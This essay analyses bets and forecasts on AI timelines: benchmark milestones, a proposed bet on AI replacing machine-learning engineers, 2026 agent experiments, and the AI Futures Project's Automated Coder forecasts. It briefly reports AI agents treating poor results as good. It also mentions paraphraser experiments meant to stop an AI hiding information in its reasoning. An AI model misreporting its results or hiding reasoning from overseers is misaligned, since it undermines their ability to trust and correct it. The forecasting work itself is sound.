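The scoring method was also disputable. The original MMLU software compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) had each model write out a letter instead, because companies such as Anthropic didn't give outsiders the probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu had excluded results that broke a benchmark's original rules, so a determined bettor could have objected to almost any recent score.

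Whether the APPS milestone was met is unclear because it required a published score, and developers had moved on to other tests. OpenAI's announcement of o1, for instance, rates its programming on problems from the contest site Codeforces and doesn't mention APPS. Barnett had foreseen this in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, where he wrote that he was very likely to lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on his benchmarks.

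Readers' predictions had been just as inaccurate, some too early and others too late. In 2022, one reader who worked on robots predicted that none of the seven items on the list would happen by 2026, and only the billion-dollar training run by 2030. Another expected all seven by 2024.

### What the loss was evidence of

Barnett said he lost because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Both reasons seem right. AI progressed faster than either the pair or Christiano expected, but a more careful bettor with the same timelines would have refused these terms.

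Two out of seven is an easier target than it looks. If each milestone had a 25% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least two would be 56%, so someone could think each one unlikely and still expect to lose the bet. The milestones weren't independent, though. Better reasoning in language models would help with exams, mathematics and programming all at once, so it was likely that either several would happen or hardly any would. Both of the milestones that clearly happened were in mathematics.

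The loss also couldn't have given Barnett much evidence about AGI, because he had already put the chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. By Bayes' rule, losing could then at most double the probability he gave any hypothesis, even one that made the loss certain.

Barnett's timelines did shorten a great deal. *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gives a median of 2047 and a most likely year of around 2035 for transformative AI, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, or something comparable. He had used ChatGPT and found that language models reasoned better than he had thought. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and had come to expect regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. None of his reasons was a milestone from the bet, although one was that companies might increase their training budgets faster than he had assumed.

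After Barnett conceded, a reader told him the rational response was to accept the original post's dates, 2025 to 2029. Barnett said it depended on what people meant by AGI. His median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. The second median was still that late because war, regulation or other setbacks might intervene.

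This was a fair answer, because the benchmarks were close to his first definition but far from his second. The post's own claim is also still unresolved, since its seven years don't end until April 2029.

### Passing a narrow test and failing one

Benchmarks are attractive for bets because a computer can mark the answers. But tests that are this easy to mark tend to be narrow, with short questions and one accepted answer, and a system can often pass without the ability the test was supposed to measure. It may have seen the questions before. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which they take as possible evidence of memorisation. The marking may also be too lenient, as it was for APPS.

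A model can also have the ability that a test measures but lack other abilities that people associate with it. When o1 beat experts with PhDs on a set of science questions, OpenAI cautioned that this didn't make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. A person who can answer those questions can usually also plan an experiment and notice when it has gone wrong, but a good exam score is much weaker evidence that an AI can do these things.

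Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. A program that can't learn to play chess as well as a human beginner is not AGI, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and wasn't close to AGI. The reader who gave the post's claim 30% would raise that to only 41% if two milestones happened by 2030, but would cut it to 2% if no more than one happened. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet would therefore provide much stronger evidence about short timelines if they won than if they lost.

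This holds only if dangerous AI would need the abilities on the list. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, put away dishes or solve mathematics word problems. The post's author replied that driving and handling objects depend on excellent video and control, but a dangerous AI could be extremely good at software engineering and little better than existing systems at modelling the physical world. In that scenario, the author thought AI was likely to reach only the exam and programming benchmarks among the seven milestones, though the two mathematics ones were also plausible.

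The author seems to have been right that AI can gain one of these abilities without the others. AI won olympiad gold before any robot met the dishwasher milestone. An AI's failure to put away dishes is therefore weak evidence against short timelines, and its failure to get 80% in virology is no evidence at all, because the answer key is wrong. A missing result also doesn't show that AI can't do something. One reader noted that top researchers might be able to program the dishwasher robot in a weekend but never choose to do it.

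One reader suggested requiring three or four milestones instead of two. With a threshold of three, the 2026 bet would have depended on exams, programming or training compute, and the two sides could have argued over any of them. Another reader wanted a milestone closer to what people feared, such as an AI company having an AI write its essential algorithms, perhaps with humans checking them. That would have been much better evidence about AGI than a MATH score, but the bettors would first have had to agree on which algorithms were essential.

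## A proposed bet: AI standing in for machine-learning engineers

Over dinner some time after their 2023 debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil came up with a milestone much closer to real AI research than an exam score. Kokotajlo described it in a comment under the dialogue by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues. He was a philosopher who had many ideas for experiments on AI models but didn't write code. With a few machine-learning (ML) engineers, who build and debug the software for training and testing models, he could have run them. He asked when AI assistants would let him carry out most of his ideas by "basically substituting for ML engineers". He would still design the experiments and interpret the results, while the AI discussed them with him and wrote and debugged the code.

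Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years. Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15, and confirmed that Kokotajlo had summarised his view accurately. The debate took place in November 2023, so the 4 years end in November 2027 at the earliest, and the 15 years in November 2038.

Under the proposal, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if the milestone came within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. The proposal doesn't mention money, which suited Kokotajlo, who expected money to be worth much less to him after AGI.

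### Why it looked like a good test

Kokotajlo's two examples of his ideas were testing models for dangerous capabilities and running simple experiments with "paraphrasers", which reword an AI's written reasoning so that the AI can't hide information in its choice of words. These experiments had no published answer key, so an AI couldn't pass by memorising one, as it could with MMLU. Kokotajlo would also see for himself within a few years whether he was getting his experiments done.

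Informed people also disagreed about the milestone. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, two researchers predicted that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Based on how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected coding assistants to keep improving but to have only a modest effect on AI research.

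ML engineering matters for timelines because AI that can do it may speed up the development of better AI. Kokotajlo guessed that his research team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with an AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Habryka objected that recent progress seemed to have come mostly from more computing power, which faster engineers can't supply. Kokotajlo replied that roughly half of the progress had come from better algorithms. Cotra agreed that the algorithms could still improve a lot, but doubted that the first AI that seemed to be doing an engineer's job would bring a tenfold speed-up. She expected that to come later, after companies had reorganised their work around such systems.

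The terms have a gap between the two deadlines. If AI reached the milestone in the eighth year, Kokotajlo would already have moved towards Erdil's view, and Erdil's forecast would then be wrong too.

### How far the result should move someone

Suppose an onlooker gives short timelines a 20% chance, and thinks they make the milestone 80% likely within four years. How much she learns from the result depends on how likely the milestone would be if timelines were long. The numbers here are only illustrative:

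| What the onlooker believes about coding | Chance of the milestone under long timelines | Her chance of short timelines if it happens | Her chance of short timelines if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs general ability | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| It can come long before general ability | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| She is undecided, half and half | 35% | 36% | 7% |

In the top row, either result would change her mind a great deal. Her prior odds are 1:4, and the likelihood ratio for success is 80% over 10%, or 8, so success moves her to 2:1, or 67%. If the milestone doesn't happen, the ratio is 20% over 90%, which lowers her probability to about 5%.

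In the middle row, the same success raises her estimate only from 20% to 25%. She expected AI to learn to code fairly soon whether or not AGI was near, so she learns little when it does.

The undecided onlooker learns more about coding than about timelines. She starts with 20% on short timelines, 40% on long timelines with coding arriving early, and 40% on long timelines with coding needing general ability. After a success, these become 36%, 55% and 9%. She now thinks it unlikely that coding needs general ability and is far off, but she still thinks timelines are probably long.

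Kokotajlo and Erdil said only "probably", which supports a likelihood ratio smaller than 8. Kokotajlo must have meant a chance of at least 50% within 4 years. Erdil must have meant at most 50% within 15 years, which is about 17% within 4 years if the chance is the same each year. At those limits the ratio is about 3, so a success would move an onlooker from 20% to 43%, less than it would have if the forecasts had been firmer.

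### Can AI be a good engineer and little else?

Cotra thought an AI could replace machine-learning engineers and still lack other human abilities, as her comparison with grizzly bears suggests. A Stone Age baby could learn to code if it grew up today, but she doubted that an AI trained to code would quickly learn to hunt antelope if given a body. She found Erdil's slow future plausible because AI might have such gaps.

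Erdil was more inclined to think that engineering needed broad ability. Kokotajlo asked him what would go wrong if a company tried to use the AI of 2030 as an engineer. Erdil answered that it might lose track during long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code that ran badly, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. The proposed bet excludes only the last problem, because Kokotajlo would choose the research himself.

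A reader of the debate made a stronger version of Erdil's case, arguing that debugging complex code might take such a varied mix of exploration, logic and analysis that only a general AI could do it well. The reader also pointed out that AI developers had vast amounts of text to train on but few records of people working through a problem for days or weeks. The reader thought developers would probably need new techniques and doubted they could find and perfect them within four years. Kokotajlo thought a few years of tinkering with existing methods might be enough.

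Even if AI can learn engineering without general ability, AI engineers might soon build AI that has it. They could run far more experiments and fix the weaknesses that Cotra had in mind. In that case, if AI engineers arrive by 2027, AGI is very unlikely to take until 2060, and the middle row of the table is wrong. Someone with long timelines can dismiss an early success only if she thinks both that AI can learn to code without general ability and that automating coding won't speed up everything else by much.

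Kokotajlo believed that AI able to work as a remote engineer would speed everything else up, because by then it could also do much of the tedious work of making itself useful. Cotra expected more friction, but still thought that AI would meet every plausible definition of AGI within a few years of one another, with years rather than decades between coding and the rest.

Erdil thought it unlikely that AI could set off an explosion of progress by improving software alone. By 2025 this was probably his most important disagreement with people who had short timelines. He also expected AI agents to keep struggling with things that people find easy. On this view, a company could automate its engineers and still have decades of work ahead.

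This makes his side of the bet hard to understand. In the debate, he had said that AI that automated only an AI company's research might barely raise his probability of AGI. Replacing ML engineers is a smaller achievement, yet he agreed to treat it as a reason to move towards Kokotajlo's view. He may have thought it would show that progress was generally faster than he expected, which would be a good reason to update even if coding is separable from other abilities. An AI that succeeded only at coding would give him less reason to do so.

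### Months of programming, days of research

The best evidence on separability comes from 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes trying to hand over whole projects to AI. (SWE is short for software engineering.) He wrote software to coordinate several AI agents, gave them instructions that took him an hour or two to write, and left them to work almost entirely by themselves. He measured their output by how long a skilled person would have needed:

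| Work | What the AI achieved |
|---|---|
| Two software projects that would take people roughly 3 to 30 years of work each | 3 to 12 months of useful work |
| Improving something in AI research that people had already optimised well | A few days to just over a week |
| Small, relatively straightforward AI safety projects | A day to a few weeks |

One of the software projects matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks. He had expected this time horizon to be about 4 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long.

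He attributes the difference to how easily the AI can check its work. When a program is well specified, the AI can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. If it makes a foolish decision, it usually finds out and recovers. Easy checking also helps in training, as it does with mathematical proofs.

Most research isn't like this, because an experiment may be too expensive to repeat, or may run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. On Greenblatt's safety projects, the AI's main weakness was poor judgement. It made somewhat bad choices and treated results as good when they weren't. On the research problem that people had already optimised, it wasn't good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general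 ability to act as an agent.

Greenblatt also estimated that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of its time horizon on METR's tasks. Combined with his factor of 20, that would make the horizon 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software as on ordinary work at an AI company. The outcome of a bet on programming could therefore depend on which programs the bettors had in mind.

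These results show that coding is largely separable. AI could do months of programming while it was still bad at choosing what to investigate, so long programming projects don't require AGI. But the results don't show that this gap will last. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%. That doubles the odds, a slightly smaller increase than the undecided onlooker's after a success. He had several reasons, including an expected increase in the computing power that companies use for training.

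Greenblatt also estimated the time between two milestones. The first is AI becoming so valuable in AI research that a leading company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. The second is AI beating top experts at essentially all remote research. If the first happens before 2035, his median for the wait until the second was about 1.75 years. The first milestone is much more demanding than Kokotajlo's, but the estimate is closer to Cotra's few years than to Erdil's decades. Greenblatt warned that his numbers weren't very stable.

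### Has AI reached the milestone?

Kokotajlo's ideas fall between Greenblatt's software projects and open-ended research. An experiment with a paraphraser can be small and cheap, and Greenblatt lists some such experiments among those AI can check easily. A test for dangerous capabilities is harder to check. If a model fails it, the model may lack the capability or the test may have a bug, and a philosopher who can't read the code may not be able to tell which.

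In *Experiments with automated ML experiments* (2025), the blogger killerstorm, who isn't an ML engineer but knows the basics, describes using Claude to build and train variations on a standard language model. Claude wrote all the code, but killerstorm had to run it, install software and point Claude to particular errors, so in the spring of 2025 the AI had replaced only part of an engineer's work.

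By early 2026 AI could do much more of the job. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to test a new idea by putting something together clumsily or asking a student to run a quick test. He could now get a first answer with only Claude Code and a few days of computing time. Hernandez (2026), in *vibe research*, describes a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training program, runs a five-minute experiment, and keeps the change only if the model's score improves. That loop needs no human engineer, but it works only because each experiment's success can be measured by a single number.

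In *I stopped coding for 11 weeks and still placed 3rd on Kaggle*, Darragh (2026) describes entering a machine-learning contest with a teammate and finishing third. For eleven weeks, Darragh specified the work and checked its quality while an agent wrote the code. This looks very much like the arrangement Kokotajlo wanted. However, Darragh sent the agent about 150 messages a day, some for other projects, and knowing what to check may take an engineer's experience.

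These cases suggest that AI had probably reached the milestone by the end of 2026, at least for small experiments and on an ordinary reading. That is about a year before Kokotajlo's earliest deadline and about 12 years before Erdil's. The main doubt is that most of the people who succeeded knew how to program, and a philosopher might miss errors that they would catch. But Greenblatt says that many of the AI's mistakes were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project.

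The bet should shorten someone's timelines less than the top row of the table suggests, because AI learned to program well before it learned to judge research. She should also avoid choosing the middle row just because she now knows how things turned out. In 2023 Erdil didn't expect AI engineers within 15 years, so it would have been strange for most people with long timelines to say 60% within four. The undecided row seems about right, and it takes her from 20% to 36%.

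### "Most", "basically" and a version that could be resolved

The two sides would probably first dispute what "basically substituting" means. Claude wrote all of killerstorm's code, and someone on Kokotajlo's side might say that this was basically the engineer's job. Someone on Erdil's side could answer that Claude wasn't substituting for an engineer if it had to ask killerstorm to install the software. Darragh's 150 messages a day could cause the same argument, since few managers want that much contact with an engineer.

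"Most of these ideas" is just as unclear. It could mean 51% or 90%, and Kokotajlo gave only two examples. His ideas would change over the four years. He might become more ambitious as AI improved, which would make the milestone harder to reach, or stop thinking about experiments that AI couldn't run, which would make it easier. He would also be judging his own bet.

The promise to update was vague too. Erdil could have kept it by moving his median from 40 years to 39.

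Two prediction markets use more specific criteria. *AI for AI 1* (2024) asks when AI will do "intern-level" ML engineering, and lists tasks such as turning a paper into a rough working program, comparing two models, and avoiding trivial mistakes like testing a model on its own training data. It excludes others, such as inventing new algorithms. The companion market, *AI for AI 2* (2024), asks about a senior engineer's technical work and specifies the job as it was in 2024, so that the standard doesn't rise as engineers start to use AI. Traders are still warned that it will resolve "somewhat subjectively".

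In 2023 Kokotajlo and Erdil could have agreed on terms like these:

1. Kokotajlo writes one-page descriptions of 20 experiments and gives them to an arbiter, who keeps them secret. An independent engineer confirms that each would take a competent ML engineer of 2023 between two days and three weeks.
2. By 30 November 2027, someone who can't program attempts all 20 with AI that anyone can buy. She may spend up to three hours on each, discussing it with the AI and looking at results. She may not write code, fix errors or get help from an engineer.
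3. The AI does everything else, including installing software and running the experiments, on the computing budget that a human engineer would have had.
4. Two engineers check the finished work. An experiment counts if they find no mistake that would change its conclusion.
5. Kokotajlo wins if at least 15 of the 20 count.
6. Before signing, each man writes down his probability that the AI will pass, and what his median for AGI will be if it does and if it doesn't.

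Luck can still affect whether the AI reaches the threshold of 15. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each experiment, independently of the others, it has a 99% chance of passing. With a 60% chance at each, it has about a 13% chance of passing. Human engineers make mistakes too, so the two checkers should also mark some experiments that people built, without knowing which ones they are.

These terms would reduce the arguments, but a description clear enough for an arbiter is clearer than most research ideas. The terms would also leave out an important part of an engineer's job that Kokotajlo's looser version included, which is noticing when the boss has asked for the wrong thing. The bettors could put it back by having the arbiter hide a flaw in a few of the descriptions, such as a measurement that can't answer the question, and requiring the AI to point it out.

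Researchers have since run a somewhat similar test, which Jack Clark describes in his newsletter. An agent had to work out the thermal properties of an unknown material from a few heating experiments it designed and a simulator that might be wrong. When the simulator left out some real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

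## The Automated Coder: when a company would sooner dismiss its engineers than its AI

Kokotajlo and Erdil's proposed bet was about replacing the few engineers that one philosopher needed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a broader milestone, the Automated Coder, which covers all the programming at a leading AI company. It is reached when the company would rather dismiss its engineers than stop using AI for coding.

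A company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather keep its AI without its engineers than its engineers without AI. The engineers may still be well worth their pay at that point, because a company with both will do better than with either alone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which made this the group's main coding milestone, also defines it more exactly. With no human coders, the AI must keep the company's work going as fast as human coders would without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

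The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", was much harder by definition. A superhuman coder has to match a workforce made up of 30 copies of each of the same coders, with every copy as good as the best coder and working 30 times as fast. That workforce is equivalent to at least 900 times the original one. Even so, the group treats the older milestone as only somewhat more demanding, presumably because a company whose AI can do all the coding will soon find ways to run it faster and in more copies.

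The forecasters chose this milestone because AI research might speed up once writing the code for experiments no longer causes delays. Their model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the Automated Coder marks the end of this stage. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

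The group predicts when the milestone will arrive by first estimating how much "effective compute" an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. The model then projects when a company will have enough, running many times with different inputs. Since August 2026 the group has estimated the requirement in three ways, from time horizons, from coding uplift and from revenue.

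### Time horizon: one year or 125?

The group's time-horizon method extends METR's trend to the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80% success. Nobody knows what that length is. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years of human work to one; Lifland's at the time was 125 years.

Lifland explained the difference to a reader in the comments on AI Futures Project's April update. Kokotajlo thinks a less reliable AI would be good enough and that the tasks are shorter. Part of their disagreement is about how to count work that many people do at once. If 125 engineers build a system together in a year, that could count as a one-year task or a 125-year task. Kokotajlo also argues that the AI could start with shorter tasks, provided its time horizon then grows fast enough to stay ahead of the work it has to do. Lifland said he didn't fully understand this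 argument.

Going from one year to 125 years takes about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's 4.5 months each. But in the model, the increase delays the Automated Coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

This faster-than-exponential growth is controversial. The argument for it rests on the forecast that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at regular intervals.

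Kokotajlo supports the argument with a toy model. Suppose an AI starts a task 10 points ahead of a person because it knows so much, but then gains 4 points an hour while the person gains 5. The person catches up after 10 hours, and that is the AI's time horizon. An AI that gains 4.9 points an hour has a horizon of 100 hours. At 5 points an hour the person never catches up, so a small improvement has taken the horizon from 100 hours to infinity. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

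A physicist who commented on AI Futures Project's December model found infinite horizons "unphysical" and unnecessary. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career coding codes for 10 years, so an AI that could reliably do 10-year tasks would already be superhuman. Chess programs overtook people long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are still finite. The physicist thought even a one-month horizon at 80% success might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that his conclusion also holds when performance levels off over time, as it does in reality, but he accepted that ordinary exponential growth with a lower threshold was a reasonable view.

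The threshold and the shape of the curve therefore have to be chosen together. By Todd's dating, AI could do three-hour tasks at 80% success in April 2026. If that time horizon doubles every four months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate, and never speeds up, it reaches the proposed thresholds on these dates:

| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 3 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work (the physicist's lowest figure) | 5.8 | March 2028 |
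| 1 year (Kokotajlo) | 9.4 | mid-2029 |
| 10 years (the physicist's career total) | 12.7 | July 2030 |
| 125 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | September 2031 |

The choice of threshold alone moves the date by three and a half years, and the shape of the curve can move it more. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo was using a higher threshold and a slower trend, switching to ordinary exponential growth delayed his date by five years, to 2034.

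A single number also makes the measurements look more solid than they are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The kind of task also affects the horizon, as Greenblatt found with easily checked software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that real work at those companies is far messier than the tests. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

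METR's tests could also make AI look worse than it is. One reader pointed out that METR originally ran models with very simple tools, and that better tools, perhaps built by the AI itself, could break a long project into short pieces. An author agreed that this might justify a somewhat lower threshold. Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring by 2027 because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more.

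### Coding uplift: from 2x to 20x

Coding uplift is the authors' favourite method, and it supplied about half the weight in Kokotajlo's August forecast. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives engineers no help. The authors therefore track uplift minus one, the speed that AI adds, and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

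Kokotajlo's median estimates in AI Futures Project's August update were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. The added speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Here is the same calculation with other inputs:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to go | Date |
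|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |

The second row uses the threshold the full model produces. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because a company might use AI for coding less efficiently than it uses people. This changes the forecast by only four months, so the threshold matters much less here than for time horizons.

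The present uplift matters more. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures come from a METR study of programmers, and the 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the same 5-month doubling time, starting from 1.04x instead of 2x adds almost two years. When the added speed is close to zero, a small measurement error can equal several doublings.

The 3.5-month doubling time is also based on reports from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the added speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

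Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they always claim three times the added speed they really get, the real figure still grew twelvefold and the doubling time is right. A bigger problem is that the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey was little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

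By October, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. If that were their true coding uplift, the formula with a 5-month doubling time would put the Automated Coder four months away. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

To see why a 20x speedup could mean that a company can manage without engineers, suppose AI instantly does every part of the job that it can, and engineers do the rest. At 2x, engineers do half of the original work, and at 20x they do 5%. To match engineers working alone, AI has to finish that last 5% in the time they took to do the whole job. It can therefore be 20 times slower than engineers at the hardest parts, as long as it can do them.

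A reader raised this problem in the comments on AI Futures Project's August update. The reader argued that however much AI multiplies engineers' output, a company with no engineers would still produce nothing, and asked for evidence of AI working independently. An author replied that uplift was a valid proxy because AI was already taking on more and more of the work and would continue until it could do all of it. The reader answered that managers who know how to code might soon be able to delegate whole projects to AI, but a company without coders would have nowhere to get such managers.

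On reflection, the reader thought 32x could be too high or too low. Programmers' uplift might level off well below 32x while managers came to rely on AI directly, or the best programmers might go far past 32x before any manager was ready to do without them.

The author's reply is reasonable as long as no small part of the job takes much longer to automate than the rest. Halstead suggested that checking AI's work might be such a part. If AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill, engineers will have to keep doing the checking, and the uplift trend could slow down.

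The full model also allows for the opposite effect, in which uplift grows faster as AI automates more of the work and speeds up its own development. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple calculation.

### Revenue

The third method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the capability of its models, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The method assumes slower revenue growth from now on, of five to seven times a year, and uses a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

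Suppose the leading company's annual revenue was $50 billion in July 2026 and grows sixfold each year. It would reach $500 billion in October 2027 and $2 trillion in August 2028, so a fourfold difference in the threshold moves the date by less than a year. If revenue only doubles each year, it would reach those thresholds in late 2029 and late 2031, so the date depends most on the growth rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. He wasn't sure whether the faster growth would last.

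Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding. It depends on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each sale. Readers added that a company could sell far more AI without getting much closer to replacing its engineers, or build much better AI and earn little from it because competitors' models were nearly as good. The forecast gives uplift more weight for this reason.

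### A choice that no company faces

A reader of the April update objected that the milestone depends on a purely hypothetical decision, since no company has to choose between all of its engineers and all of its AI. Suppose Kokotajlo thought that the Automated Coder had arrived and Lifland thought that it hadn't. The reader argued that they couldn't settle their disagreement by imagining what would happen after each choice, because a company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would fall behind its competitors and fail. The answer would be obvious only once AI was so far past the milestone that the company hardly needed its engineers.

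One author accepted these weaknesses and asked whether the reader had a better idea. The group had considered various alternatives, "which all seemed worse".

The more exact definition removes the imaginary decision but still compares two things nobody can observe at a working AI company. Few engineers there now work without AI, and after years of leaving most of the coding to it, they may have become slower on their own. That would bring the milestone closer even if the AI didn't improve.

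A company could get some evidence, though biased, by comparing a week when its AI is out of service with a week when its engineers are all on holiday. An AI outage stops work immediately, while the damage from a bad design decision that an engineer would have prevented may go unnoticed for months. Kokotajlo and Lifland could still disagree about what the result meant.

Another reader proposed comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. The reader argued that a company values AI coders as much as human ones when the two amounts are about equal. Layoffs would be a poor measure because labour laws affect them. A bet on spending would be much easier to resolve, since an auditor could check both figures.

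Spending is a poor guide to whether AI can replace anyone. An airline can spend more on fuel than on pilots, but it still can't fly without pilots. Spending also depends on price. If AI becomes ten times cheaper and a company uses three times as much, its AI spending falls by 70% even though it relies on AI more than before.

An AI company poses a further difficulty because it runs its own models on computers it already pays for. Suppose one spends $20 billion a year on computing and employs 2,000 engineers at $500,000 each. The 5% of computing power in the exact definition would cost $1 billion, the same as its engineers. The company could spend that much on AI coding tools long before they could do the whole job. It could also move the date by charging itself what the models cost to run instead of the price customers pay.

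The author's reply therefore holds up against this alternative. A bet on the spending milestone would be less ambiguous, but the result would reflect the size of the company's AI budget more than whether it still needed engineers. The Automated Coder is closer to what the forecasters care about. It works as an input to a model, where each author can interpret it in their own way, but two people betting money on it would need to agree on a test in advance.

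### From automated coding to faster research

Even perfect coding skill doesn't include the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else changes, instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. In the discussion of a note on this subject by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant said that in their own work they could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

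In the AI Futures Project's model, improvements in coding matter less and less after the Automated Coder arrives, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run experiments as fast as AI can write them. Further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

Kokotajlo thinks that research taste will probably have improved a lot by then. With his December settings, AI's research taste matched the median AI company researcher's at about the time AI made coding ten times as fast. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts. But those tasks had checkable answers, and Greenblatt had found AI's judgement weakest where answers are hard to check.

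Better research taste helps AIs that do research build successors with better taste still, but good ideas get harder to find. The model's outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research, and the first doubling of its contribution to research speed takes six months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the last, which is roughly the assumption in the original AI 2027 model, ten doublings take 19 months. If each takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take 13 years.

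With Lifland's median settings in December, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before when taste was the only thing improving. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Computing power also keeps growing in the full model, which shortens the long waits between doublings.

The same model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Lifland raised the two figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips. That still left a 40% chance that programming would be automated for more than three years before superintelligence arrived. AI could transform the economy before it became superintelligent,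 but companies would need time to put it to use.

The wait from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends far more on how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable than on any other parameter. In April, Kokotajlo's median for this parameter was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. When Lifland put 2.1 into Kokotajlo's version of the model and changed nothing else, the wait grew from 1 year to 1.75 years.

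There is little evidence for either number. The group originally estimated the parameter from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, but those measures may not be much like research taste. In August Lifland raised his figure to 2.3 because of an evaluation that P-Zero had not yet published. The group also found that it had ignored the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better algorithms, and correcting this lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast progress.

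In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Multiplying that by his 60% from December gives a rough estimate of a 30% chance of superintelligence by January 2033 by this route. His total would be somewhat higher, because the Automated Coder could also arrive after January 2030 and lead to superintelligence quickly. Someone who wins a bet on his median date for the Automated Coder could still wait many years for superintelligence.

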